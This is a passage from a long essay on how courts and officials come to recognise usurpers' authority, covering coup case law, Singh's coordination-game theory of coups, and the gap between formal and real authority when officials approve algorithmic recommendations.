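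A court that refuses to recognise a seizure of power also depends on others to obey its ruling. The exception in Mahmud's survey is *Lakanmi*, a Nigerian case. On 24 April 1970 the Supreme Court held that the country's military rulers were only an interim government, still bound by the 1963 constitution, and struck down a decree on the forfeiture of officials' assets. Fifteen days later the rulers issued another decree declaring, in language close to Kelsen's, that the coups of 1966 had been revolutions that abolished the previous legal order, and that any judgment to the contrary was "null and void". The court deferred to the decree in its next case on the subject.

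Usurpers seem to want courts to rule in their favour. Several banned courts from questioning their decrees but then let a hearing go ahead. Mahmud suggests that judges may therefore have some bargaining power, since a favourable ruling helps a new regime look legitimate. They have less once the regime realises it can replace them.

### Turning a description into a rule

The main scholarly criticism is that the courts used a theory about how lawyers describe a legal order after a revolution to decide whether the revolution had succeeded. Mahmud argues that the judges confused the basic norm, which a legal scientist presupposes, with the constitution, which people write and courts apply. This let them present themselves as neutral observers who had found a new constitution in force, when their own decision was helping to establish it. Kirkby likewise thinks Munir misread Kelsen's conceptual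 analysis as a practical test.

Kirkby also reports a problem that the Oxford lawyer John Eekelaar found in using Hart's theory for the same purpose. For Hart, the best evidence of a new rule of recognition is that officials, especially judges, follow it. That evidence is available to a historian looking back, but not to the judges themselves, who have yet to decide whether to follow the new rule. Macdonald came close to admitting this in Rhodesia when he observed that only uncertainty about the High Court's attitude had cast doubt on the government's status.

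Critics have therefore looked for political choices behind the doctrine. Claire Palley, a constitutional lawyer who had lived in Rhodesia, argued that the judges' view of the public interest reflected their place in the ruling white minority. Protecting "order" in Rhodesia meant protecting the racial land laws as well as ordinary laws such as traffic rules.

Applying Kelsen's theory literally could also produce strange results. In 1970 a new civilian government in Ghana dismissed E. K. Sallah, a manager at a state trading company, using a power to abolish any post "established" by the previous military regime. The company dated from 1961, five years before the coup. The attorney-general argued that, under the theory, the coup had destroyed every public office, so the soldiers must have established them all again. Most of the judges rejected this, and one asked whether he was supposed to find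 the basic norm in the armoured cars at Burma Camp, the army's headquarters.

Peftinas argues that the courts did not distort Kelsen's theory. Nearly all the later courts that criticised Kelsen agreed with him that a revolution can eventually create valid law. In Peftinas's view, they disagreed mainly about how soon a court may say so and what counts as a successful revolution. On this view, the criticism of *Dosso* is much stronger than the criticism of Kelsen, because Munir declared the revolution a success before anyone could have known whether it was.

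The judges argued that refusal would leave citizens without law. One Rhodesian High Court judge wrote that he had to give effect to some of the regime's measures "to avoid chaos and a vacuum in the law". People have to be able to marry, enforce contracts and report burglaries under any government. This is a reason to uphold ordinary acts, as *Asma Jilani* and *Mitchell* did, but it doesn't require a court to call the regime lawful or approve its detentions. It becomes a reason to accept a whole constitution only after many years, when most of a country's law and several of its elections depend on that constitution, as they did in Fiji by 2025.

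Mahmud would prefer judges to treat the lawfulness of a coup as a political question, as Taney did, so that courts do not validate usurpers. This approach would have spared Munir's court some embarrassment, but it would have done little for Matovu or Madzimbamuto, who would have stayed in detention without a ruling on whether anyone had the authority to hold them.

### Gabon and Madagascar

In two recent coups, constitutional courts helped install the new ruler instead of judging him afterwards. One was in Gabon, where army officers led by General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew President Ali Bongo on 30 August 2023, just after Bongo was declared the winner of another term. The officers dissolved the Constitutional Court and other institutions, then provisionally restored the court. On 4 September Oligui took his oath as transitional president before its judges. They did not rule on whether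 the coup was lawful, but they treated him as head of state by administering the oath. Voters approved a new constitution in November 2024 and elected him president the following April.

Madagascar's High Constitutional Court went further. After weeks of youth-led protests over power cuts and water shortages, an elite army unit changed sides in October 2025 and President Andry Rajoelina left the country. On 14 October the National Assembly voted to impeach him. According to DW, his office replied that he had already dissolved the assembly, so its decisions were "null and void". The unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army had taken power and suspended several institutions, including the court itself.

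The court nevertheless declared the presidency vacant that day and invited him to act as head of state. Reuters' *Madagascar's top court invites army colonel to serve as president* (2025) reports the court's reasons, which were that Rajoelina had left the country and could not perform his duties. The judges avoided the question in *Dosso* by presenting the takeover as the filling of an empty post. *Madagascar's coup leader sworn in as president* (Oelofse, 2025) reports that Randrianirina took the oath at the court three days later.

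None of the three tests fits this case easily. A few hours was too short a time to show effective control. Crowds had welcomed the soldiers, which is some evidence of acceptance, but the young protesters' hopes faded over the following months. The president's absence might have required some emergency arrangement, but not necessarily a two-year transition under the officer who had led the mutiny.

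The judges had helped Randrianirina into office, but International IDEA's *Junta replaces three Constitutional Court judges following disputed resignations* (2025) reports that in December his government announced that three of them had resigned and swore in its own appointees. All three denied having resigned.

The following spring, an opposition member of parliament, Antoine Rajerison, asked the court to remove Randrianirina for serious and repeated violations of the constitution. On 28 May 2026 the judges ruled the request inadmissible because it did not meet the constitution's requirements for removing a head of state, according to Africanews' *Madagascar's top court dismisses lawmaker's bid to oust military ruler* (2026).

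## How control becomes recognised authority

Soldiers were already taking Colonel Randrianirina's orders when Madagascar's judges invited him to act as head of state. Kelsen and Hart both make a government's legal standing depend on what officials and citizens do, but neither explains why people start obeying someone who has no right to command them. A colonel with one regiment can't force the rest of the army to follow him, and he can't put a guard in every tax office. He succeeds only if many people who could refuse his orders choose to follow them.

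### Coups as coordination problems

The American political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain that decision in *Seizing Power* (2014). He argues that a coup is a coordination game, which he defines as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes two older views that Singh rejects. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other as a violent election, in which officers support the side they agree with.

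Singh drew on 300 hours of conversation with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana, according to Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016). Most of the officers told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They joined the side more likely to win, partly to protect themselves and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers. He adds in Democracy Paradox's interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that officers dread starting a civil war. Some backed the side that seemed to be winning even though they preferred the other.

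If officers join whoever they expect to win, the plotters' main task is to look as if they have already won. Sutton (2016) highlights Singh's phrase for this, "making a fact", in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book. Singh explains in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) that a competent plotter claims to have the whole military's support, so that resistance looks futile. The claim is usually false at the time, but commanders who believe it support the plotters, which can make it true.

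The theory explains why coup plotters rush to the radio station and occupy parliament buildings that have no tactical value. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh compares this to taking down one side's flag and putting up another. He also thinks strong plotters shed little blood, because they don't need to.

### An official's choice

A small game shows how expectations can outweigh preferences. An official has to either back a coup or defend the old order before anyone knows which side will win. The numbers below are illustrative, but they reflect the risk that people who back a failed coup may go to prison or be shot.

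| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| The official backs the coup | 1 | −3 |
| The official defends the old order | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the official's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. The expected payoffs are:

Backing the coup: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

Defending the old order: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 2p

An official does better by backing the coup when 4p − 3 > 1 − 2p, which simplifies to p > 2/3. An official who thinks the coup has an even chance will therefore defend the old order.

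Suppose the official starts with a 40% estimate that the coup will succeed, or odds of 2 to 3, and then hears one of the plotters on state radio. If successful coups are twice as likely as failed ones to reach that point, the odds double to 4 to 3. Next, the plotters capture the interior ministry. If that is also twice as likely in a successful coup as in a failed one, whether or not the plotters hold the radio station, the odds double again to 8 to 3.

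| What the official knows | Chance of success | Payoff from backing | Payoff from defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup has begun | 40% | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| The plotters are on the radio | 57% | −0.71 | −0.14 |
| They also hold the ministry | 73% | −0.09 | −0.45 |

The official still defends the old order after the broadcast, but is better off backing the coup after the ministry falls, even though the official likes the plotters no more than before and the constitution hasn't changed.

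The coup's chances depend on what officials themselves do, which this calculation leaves out. Suppose a hundred officials face the same payoffs and the coup succeeds if at least sixty back it. If they all expect the others to back the coup, or all expect the others to defend the old order, each does best by doing the same. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by switching sides alone. A broadcast can move the whole group from one to the other because every listener knows that the others are listening. Separate telephone calls to each official would not do this, even with the same message.

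An official's political dislike of living under the junta does not affect the choice, because if the junta wins they will have to live under it whichever side they took. But reluctance to take part raises the threshold. If helping a coup feels wrong enough to lower the official's payoff by 1, the threshold rises from two-thirds to five-sixths. If it lowers the payoff by more than 2, the official will refuse even when the coup is certain to succeed.

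### A lieutenant on the radio

In April 1967 a military and police council governed Ghana, fourteen months after its members had overthrown President Kwame Nkrumah. Ghana-Net's *Broadcasting House Accra* describes how three junior officers, the youngest aged 22, tried to overthrow the council. They moved on the capital with a warrant officer and 119 soldiers from a reconnaissance regiment. Their leader, Lieutenant Samuel Arthur, announced on Radio Ghana that he had taken over the country, according to EAUMF's *NLC member Lt. Gen. Emmanuel Kotoka killed in coup attempt*. After heavy fighting, Lieutenant Moses Yeboah and his men killed General Emmanuel Kotoka, a member of the council.

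About 120 men could not have defeated Ghana's army. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, reports Singh's view that their coup still came close to succeeding. Their control of the radio created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing them. Unlike Voigt, Arthur claimed to have replaced the existing order. Officers who knew that a lieutenant had no authority to do this still held back.

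The attempt collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government met the plotters and arrested them. A military tribunal later had Arthur and Yeboah executed. Rabinowitz finds it odd that Singh uses this case to support his theory, because the officers' loyalty seems to have outweighed the plotters' message. The theory explains why the generals hesitated, but it explains the arrests less well, although an officer facing a few tired soldiers has better evidence of their strength than a general listening to the radio at home.

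### Rank and success

Singh also compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He sorted them by the plotters' rank. Coups from the top usually involve generals, those from the middle involve majors and colonels, and those from the bottom involve captains and anyone below them. Coups by higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed.

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a separate dataset of 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It sorts plotters by political position instead of rank. Officers who belonged to the political elite, such as chiefs of staff and junta members, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers.

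Generals succeed at coups more often than majors and colonels, who command the fighting units and should do well if coups are battles. Singh attributes this to other officers taking generals more seriously when they claim to have the army behind them. Sutton objects that generals may simply bring more force, since they can give orders to more units. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, raises the more basic difficulty that plotters choose when to act. If they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution, the success rate measures how much risk they will accept. Junior officers might then fail more often partly because they accept worse odds. But Capozza also argues that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's explanation.

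The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh, because the plotters failed even though they had the support of the senior commanders and far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and soon gave up.

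The Turkish coup of July 2016 is harder to reconcile with Singh's theory. The rebels seized the state broadcaster and announced that they were in charge, which the theory implies should have helped them. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on another channel by phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed. Singh thinks the announcement was unconvincing because a newsreader read it out and no general appeared or was named. He contrasts it with the broadcast that defeated a Spanish coup in 1981, when King Juan Carlos appeared in uniform with all his medals. This is reasonable, but the theory would be hard to test if every failed coup could be blamed on an unconvincing announcement. Orbach concludes more simply that no modern plotter can expect to control all the news.

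Orbach also thinks Singh underrates ideology. In July 1944, both the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler and those who opposed them assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. The coup collapsed once it was clear he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers had begun to think a group of rebels might win, until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. These cases are compatible with a coordination game, but they suggest that existing authority strongly affects which outcome people expect, because each officer can predict that the others will obey the emperor.

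### Acceptance as an equilibrium

John Searle, who gave counts-as rules their general form, held that institutional facts last only while enough people keep accepting them. A banknote stops being money if nobody will take it. This doesn't explain why people keep accepting such facts, or why they sometimes all stop at once. Coordination games suggest that each person's acceptance depends on what they expect others to do.

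The philosophers Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks have built a general theory on this idea. They define institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do. In their example, two neighbouring peoples avoid fighting over pasture by treating a river as the border. The river works as a border because both groups can see it and each expects the other to stay on its own side, even though it doesn't prevent anyone from crossing.

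The economist Kaushik Basu applies similar reasoning to law in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). He points out that a new statute is only ink on paper, and that police enforcement can't be taken for granted because the police also have to decide whether to follow it. A law works by changing what everyone, including police officers and judges, expects everyone else to do. The same is true of a junta's decree, but the constitution has an advantage because people are used to seeing each other follow it, and the plotters have to overcome those expectations in a few hours.

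On this account, when a court recognises a new regime, officials get another public sign of what their colleagues will do. This may be why usurpers want favourable rulings. The users who left Steem for Hive were also playing a coordination game.

It is easier to explain why an order persists by appealing to equilibrium than to explain why it has authority. Shopkeepers who all pay a protection racket may be in equilibrium, because anyone who refuses alone will have their windows broken, but they don't think the gangsters are entitled to the money. Searle thought that institutional facts give people rights and duties, while Guala and Hindriks try to reduce those to rules about how to act and what people stand to lose by breaking them. Their theory explains what a usurper needs when he first takes power, but it is less clear that it explains what officials mean years later when they call his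 successor's orders lawful.

### Obedience out of fear

In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle used "acceptance" broadly enough to include grudging acknowledgement, even by people who feel helpless to change an institution. On that view, a clerk who stamps a junta's forms out of fear has accepted the junta. Hart's condition that officials accept the rule of recognition is stricter, but he allowed them to accept it for many reasons, including self-interest and simply wanting to do as others do.

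The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that fear can't easily explain everyone's obedience. A tyrant may drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but he must lead his guards by their opinion, because he can't overpower them himself. A modern usurper must also win over his guards, unless he can replace them with machines.

The coordination game suggests one way around Hume's argument. Each guard may obey because he is afraid of the other guards, who obey for the same reason. A regime could then rest on fear without a single willing supporter. Making people more afraid also helps plotters win. If the penalty for defending a fallen order rises from 1 to 3, an official should back the coup once its chance of success exceeds one-half, rather than two-thirds. Capozza argues that this works only up to a point, because a junta can become too frightening to be worth joining.

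Regimes of this kind can collapse quickly. On 21 December 1989, Romanian television was broadcasting a live speech by the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu when people in the crowd began to boo. Viewers who had hidden their opinions could now see that others shared them. The next day the army changed sides and Ceaușescu fled Bucharest by helicopter.

Obedience out of fear is therefore enough to make a usurper's orders effective, and in that limited sense it counts as acceptance. But it is poor evidence that people would still obey if they learned that their neighbours had stopped. Officials who think a government is entitled to their obedience have a reason to stay at their posts when its opponents seem to be winning, which officials who obey only out of fear lack. The middle-ranking officers in Accra may have had such a reason. While everyone obeys, an outsider can hardly tell whether people are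 afraid or think the government is entitled to their obedience. Courts faced this difficulty when they looked for popular support under Bishop's government in Grenada.

### Martial law in South Korea

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. Unlike Voigt or Arthur, he held an office with a relevant power, since the constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. It also requires him to lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it, and gives him no power to suspend the assembly. The army's chief of staff, General Park An-su, nevertheless issued a decree as martial law commander that banned all political activity, including the assembly's, and put the media under military control.

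Yoon ordered two senior commanders to seize the assembly building before its members could vote. Armed soldiers and police blockaded it, but 190 of the 300 members got inside, some by climbing the fence. Shortly after one in the morning all 190 voted to end martial law. The troops began to withdraw, and the cabinet lifted martial law at about half past four.

Soldiers who were able to drag the assembly's members out before the one o'clock vote could still have done so afterwards. But the members had now exercised a constitutional power in front of the whole country, and every soldier could expect the others to know it. This fits Basu's view of law well. The vote may have mattered less than it seems, though, because many soldiers were already reluctant. The Constitutional Court later attributed the assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their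 orders half-heartedly.

According to Orbach, Singh's book concludes that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup and that civilians hardly matter unless they can influence officers. The crowds outside the assembly are evidence against the first claim, though they may have mattered because they influenced officers, which the second claim allows for. Yoon's attempt was also a self-coup, in which someone who already holds office tries to escape its limits. Rabinowitz doubts that such cases belong in the same category as other coups. A president begins with the obedience that other plotters have to win, which makes Yoon's failure more striking.

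The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December with 204 votes. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office, finding that his decree lacked legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures. The criminal cases took longer. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that on 9 July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first of his cases to reach it.

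Part of that case concerned the cabinet's right to deliberate before a declaration of martial law. Yoon called eleven ministers to his office shortly before he went on television, but several of them testified that he told them his decision and did not ask for their views. He failed to call nine others, or told them too late. The courts found that he then falsified the official proclamation to hide this lapse and later destroyed the document. They also convicted him of using the presidential security service to resist arrest after his impeachment. Another court had sentenced him to life for rebellion, and his appeal was still pending in July. General Park was sentenced to ten years for his role, the kind of penalty that the −3 in the game represents.

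### Refusing to recognise coups

Other states can refuse to treat a junta as a government, even though they can't give orders to its soldiers. African leaders committed to this in the Lomé Declaration of July 2000, and the African Union (AU), founded two years later, suspends member states after unconstitutional changes of government.

Coups became much rarer as policies of this kind spread. On the Media cites a count by the political scientists Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell, who found roughly twelve attempts a year in the 1960s and at most three by 2016. Singh thinks the norm against coups is partly responsible. Coups were less common where condemnation was stronger and where donors were more likely to cut off money. He gives most weight to the change in plotters' language. Juntas once said openly that soldiers governed better than politicians, but later ones denied having carried out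 a coup and promised to restore democracy soon.

None of this proves that refusing recognition prevents coups. The Cold War ended in the same period, so the superpowers had less reason to encourage coups. Many countries also grew richer, and coups are less common in richer countries. A junta may also change its language only to tell foreign donors what they want to hear.

ISS Africa's *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions* counts seven AU suspensions between June 2019 and August 2023, two of them for Sudan. Suspension seldom returns an overthrown government to power. More often, the new rulers stay, hold an election and win it. This happened in Gabon, which the AU readmitted in April 2025, weeks after General Oligui's election, although the AU's charter on democracy bars coup leaders from standing in such elections.

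In Mali, soldiers accepted a civilian-led transitional government after their coup of August 2020. Nine months later the coup's leader, Assimi Goïta, who had become vice-president, arrested the interim president and prime minister. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* notes that he justified this second coup as a defence of the transition's own charter. The African Union (AU) has applied its policy on coups unevenly. ECDPM, a European think tank, describes the policy as reactive and full of loopholes, and cites the AU's compromise over Chad in 2021, when the army installed the late president's son. After the AU suspended Madagascar, ADF Magazine's *AU under scrutiny over inability to prevent wave of coups* (2025) quoted an analyst, Ryan Cummings, who thinks suspension has become the AU's only means of responding.

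The coordination game helps to explain why suspension so rarely reverses a coup. If other states punished the individuals who joined the junta, so that an official gained nothing from backing a successful coup instead of gaining 1, the threshold would rise from two-thirds to four-fifths. But cuts in aid hurt the whole country, including officials who defended the old order, so, like an official's dislike of the junta, they cancel out when the official compares the two sides. The threat of cuts can still deter plotters from attempting a coup, provided they believe it. Singh recommends making sanctions almost automatic for this reason. He also points out that Western governments have spared countries they consider important, such as Egypt, and that juntas can now turn to Russia or China for help.

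Refusing recognition has a more direct effect when it changes who officials expect to win. In December 2016 President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election and refused to leave office. The neighbouring states recognised the winner, Adama Barrow, who took his oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on 19 January 2017. They sent troops across the border the same day. The head of the Gambian army said his soldiers would not fight, and Jammeh left the country two days later.

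## Control exercised through people who hold the authority

President Jammeh lost power when his own army would no longer fight for him. Someone who works through the lawful officeholder avoids that danger, because soldiers and clerks already have reason to obey the officeholder's orders. As in Jones and Sergot's example of the registrar, the person behind the officeholder needs no power of their own. If a minister signs whatever an adviser recommends, the decisions have legal effect because the minister has the institutional power to make them, but the adviser is in effect choosing them.

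### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole point out that shareholders have limited control over a company's directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

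In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one project or none. There are at least three projects, which look the same at first, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one at random. The principal has formal authority. She learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, but each equal increase takes more effort than the last.

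An informed principal picks her favourite project, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because on average his favourite is better for her than no project. His real authority is therefore (1 − E)e, the probability that he is informed and she is not.

The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average. The number α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his choices serve her interests. Similarly, the agent's favourite is worth b to him and hers is worth βb. If gP and gA are the costs of their efforts, their expected payoffs are:

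Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

Each of them works harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains. This gives two first-order conditions, in which g′ is the extra cost of a small increase in the probability:

Principal: (1 − αe)B = gP′(E)

Agent: (1 − E)b = gA′(e)

The principal's condition explains why she checks less when the agent is capable. If she is informed she gets B, but if she isn't she still expects αeB from accepting the agent's proposals. Investigating is worth only the difference to her, which shrinks as e rises.

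Suppose α is 0.9 and the principal's cost is BE²/2, so her condition becomes E = 1 − αe. The agent's ability is held fixed in the table.

| Agent's chance of being informed (e) | Principal's chance (E) | Agent's real authority | Principal's payoff as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The agent's chance of being informed less than doubles, but his real authority more than triples. The principal is better off at every step, so she has no reason to resist, provided she is right about α. If she believed α was 0.9 when it was really 0.3, her payoff in the last row would be 0.38. If she had known the true value, she would have checked much more and received 0.54.

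These figures assume that the principal investigates at the same time as the agent. Many people who approve recommendations start checking only once they have one in front of them. Aghion and Tirole note that E then no longer depends on e. The principal already has a proposal and gains (1 − α)B by becoming informed, so her effort depends on how far she trusts the agent's choices. With the same cost function, E = 1 − α. Suppose e is 0.95 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.9, perhaps because she has hired an agent who shares more of her aims. E falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the agent's real authority rises from 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, without any change in formal rights.

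Overload and urgency have a similar effect. A manager with many subordinates has less attention for each of them, and one who will lose money by waiting makes only a cursory check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. A firm therefore does best to give its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because an overloaded manager can credibly promise to leave people alone. This benefit depends on the agent working harder when it is less likely to be overruled. If a program searches just as thoroughly however likely it is to be overruled, a user who doesn't check its work loses control and gets no extra initiative in return.

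### Authority on loan

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who hands over formal authority by contract. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that a boss can do this inside an organisation, because she can always overturn a subordinate's decision. In their view she can delegate only informally, by promising not to interfere, and no court will enforce the promise. It therefore holds only while both sides do better by continuing the arrangement.

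Suppose a boss has promised not to overrule her subordinates. Overruling one today would gain her 10, but her staff would then stop showing initiative, and she would lose 3 a year from next year on. If she values each year at 80% of the one before, the future losses are worth 12 today, so she keeps her promise. If she values each year at only 70% of the one before, they are worth 7, so she breaks it. A promise to leave subordinates alone is therefore least credible when the boss has a lot to gain by breaking it or expects to leave soon.

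A principal's threat to take authority back can also lose credibility. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal gets nothing if she rejects a proposal and αB on average if she accepts it. Unless she can learn more, she has no reason to carry out the threat. Suppose a benefits agency lets software assess every claim for ten years, and its experienced assessors retire. The minister may still have the legal right to overturn any assessment, but the software's supplier would know that to take the work back, she would have to train new assessors while unpaid claims piled up.

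A superior who rarely intervenes may still be in control. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. Such a superior is choosing not to use her authority, whereas one who approves proposals she can't judge has no real choice. An outsider who saw only the signatures could easily confuse the two.

### How often people overrule a machine

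Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, adjusting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Researchers have made such counts for algorithmic advice, and the results vary widely.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which judges received recommendations from the PSA, a tool that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. The review also cites several studies from 2025 that found frequent overrides. An algorithm's advice can have a much smaller effect in the laboratory. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

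These percentages are not directly comparable. A judge who would have released a defendant anyway also counts as following a recommendation to release. If an official would have made the same decision as the machine in 60 cases out of 100, and gives way in 10 of the other 40, the official has followed the machine 70% of the time but deferred to it in only a quarter of their disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts acceptance only where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, with separate counts for correct and incorrect advice. Where there was no record of a first answer, it estimates disagreement from a control group that worked without AI.

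*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that a machine hasn't flagged, which is the other way of relying on it too much.

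Advice can also influence people who don't fully accept it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, participants followed a non-binding AI recommendation partially and selectively, combining it with their own earlier judgment. The advice changed the amount and kind of risk they took but did not detectably improve their risk-adjusted returns. A log that recorded only approvals and rejections would not show this influence.

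Together, the experiments are evidence against the idea that people automatically hand their decisions to a machine. But volunteers in a study don't have a long queue of files to work through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case human approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, as Aghion and Tirole's account of overload would suggest. Reliance can also decline over time. The same work cites a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool but later drifted back to their earlier habits.

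Overriding an algorithm more often does not always lead to better decisions. *Man and machine* cites a study of 62 judges in which only some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. It also cites a 2024 sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac, in which race was one of the factors that predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to make human review more than a formality. Officials can record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, and give written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers can limit workloads and audit a sample of the cases in which officials agreed. In the model, these measures raise E, but they take time that an agency may have bought the software to save.

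### What the law requires of a signature

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The request went to an officer named Celantano, who had the legal authority to grant it but mistakenly thought the sum was too large for him to waive.

After speaking to Pintarich, Celantano keyed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter in the name of the deputy commissioner. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from a bank and paid on the due date. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

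Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest and could not decide the matter again. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority accepted that the letter, read naturally, offered to settle the whole debt, but held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. The majority acknowledged that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation unlikely to arise very often.

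Voigt meant to arrest the mayor of Köpenick, but the arrest did not have its apparent legal effect because he lacked the power to make it. Celantano's apparent waiver of the interest was also ineffective, because Celantano had the power to waive it but never meant to do so.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, compared Celantano to an officer who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. He argued that such an officer has still made a decision, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter by pointing to what its employee was thinking. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because agencies were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Kerr's view protects people who rely on official letters, including the bank. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal that October.

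An official who reads a recommendation and approves it easily passes the majority's test, because the official has reached a conclusion, even if it took four seconds and rested entirely on the machine's score. A more relevant rule of administrative law is that officials may not let somebody else dictate how they use their discretion. In 1970 an English court quashed a housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel, because he had in effect left the decision to the minister of agriculture. A court could apply the same reasoning to an official who approves everything a program recommends. But someone would have to bring the case and prove what happened, and the rule does not stop an official from considering a recommendation and honestly agreeing with it.

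Legislatures can also let a computer system make a decision in place of a person. According to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. The statute should also nominate a responsible person, usually by providing that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" a minister or a senior official. Under this counts-as rule, a program's output becomes the minister's decision even if the minister has never heard of the case. The rule makes someone responsible for the result without giving that person any more control over it.

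Australia's aged-care system shows how little control the people involved may have. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a tool, mandatory since November 2025, that classifies older people for funding. Human assessors collect the information it uses but can't override the result. Many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were put in a lower category of support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate then passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' judgment instead of replacing it, but the lower house still had to approve it. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) summarises a broader bill, introduced by an independent member of parliament in September 2026, that would let humans override computer-generated decisions across the federal government.

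iTnews reports that a government bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming "a state of mind". Under the bill, a computer could supply the mental process that the judges found missing in Pintarich's case. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, objects that such decisions have no single right answer and that assessing a person's support needs requires human judgment.

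Another Australian rule can apply even where a person signs the decision. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the country's privacy principles must include information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the federal privacy regulator. *Transparency in automated decision-making*, a guide by the law firm Hamilton Locke, explains that the duty can also cover a program that only recommends a decision to a person.

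### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's government gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system meant to fight corruption in public procurement. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*, reports that Diella began as a chatbot. The country's information-society agency created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

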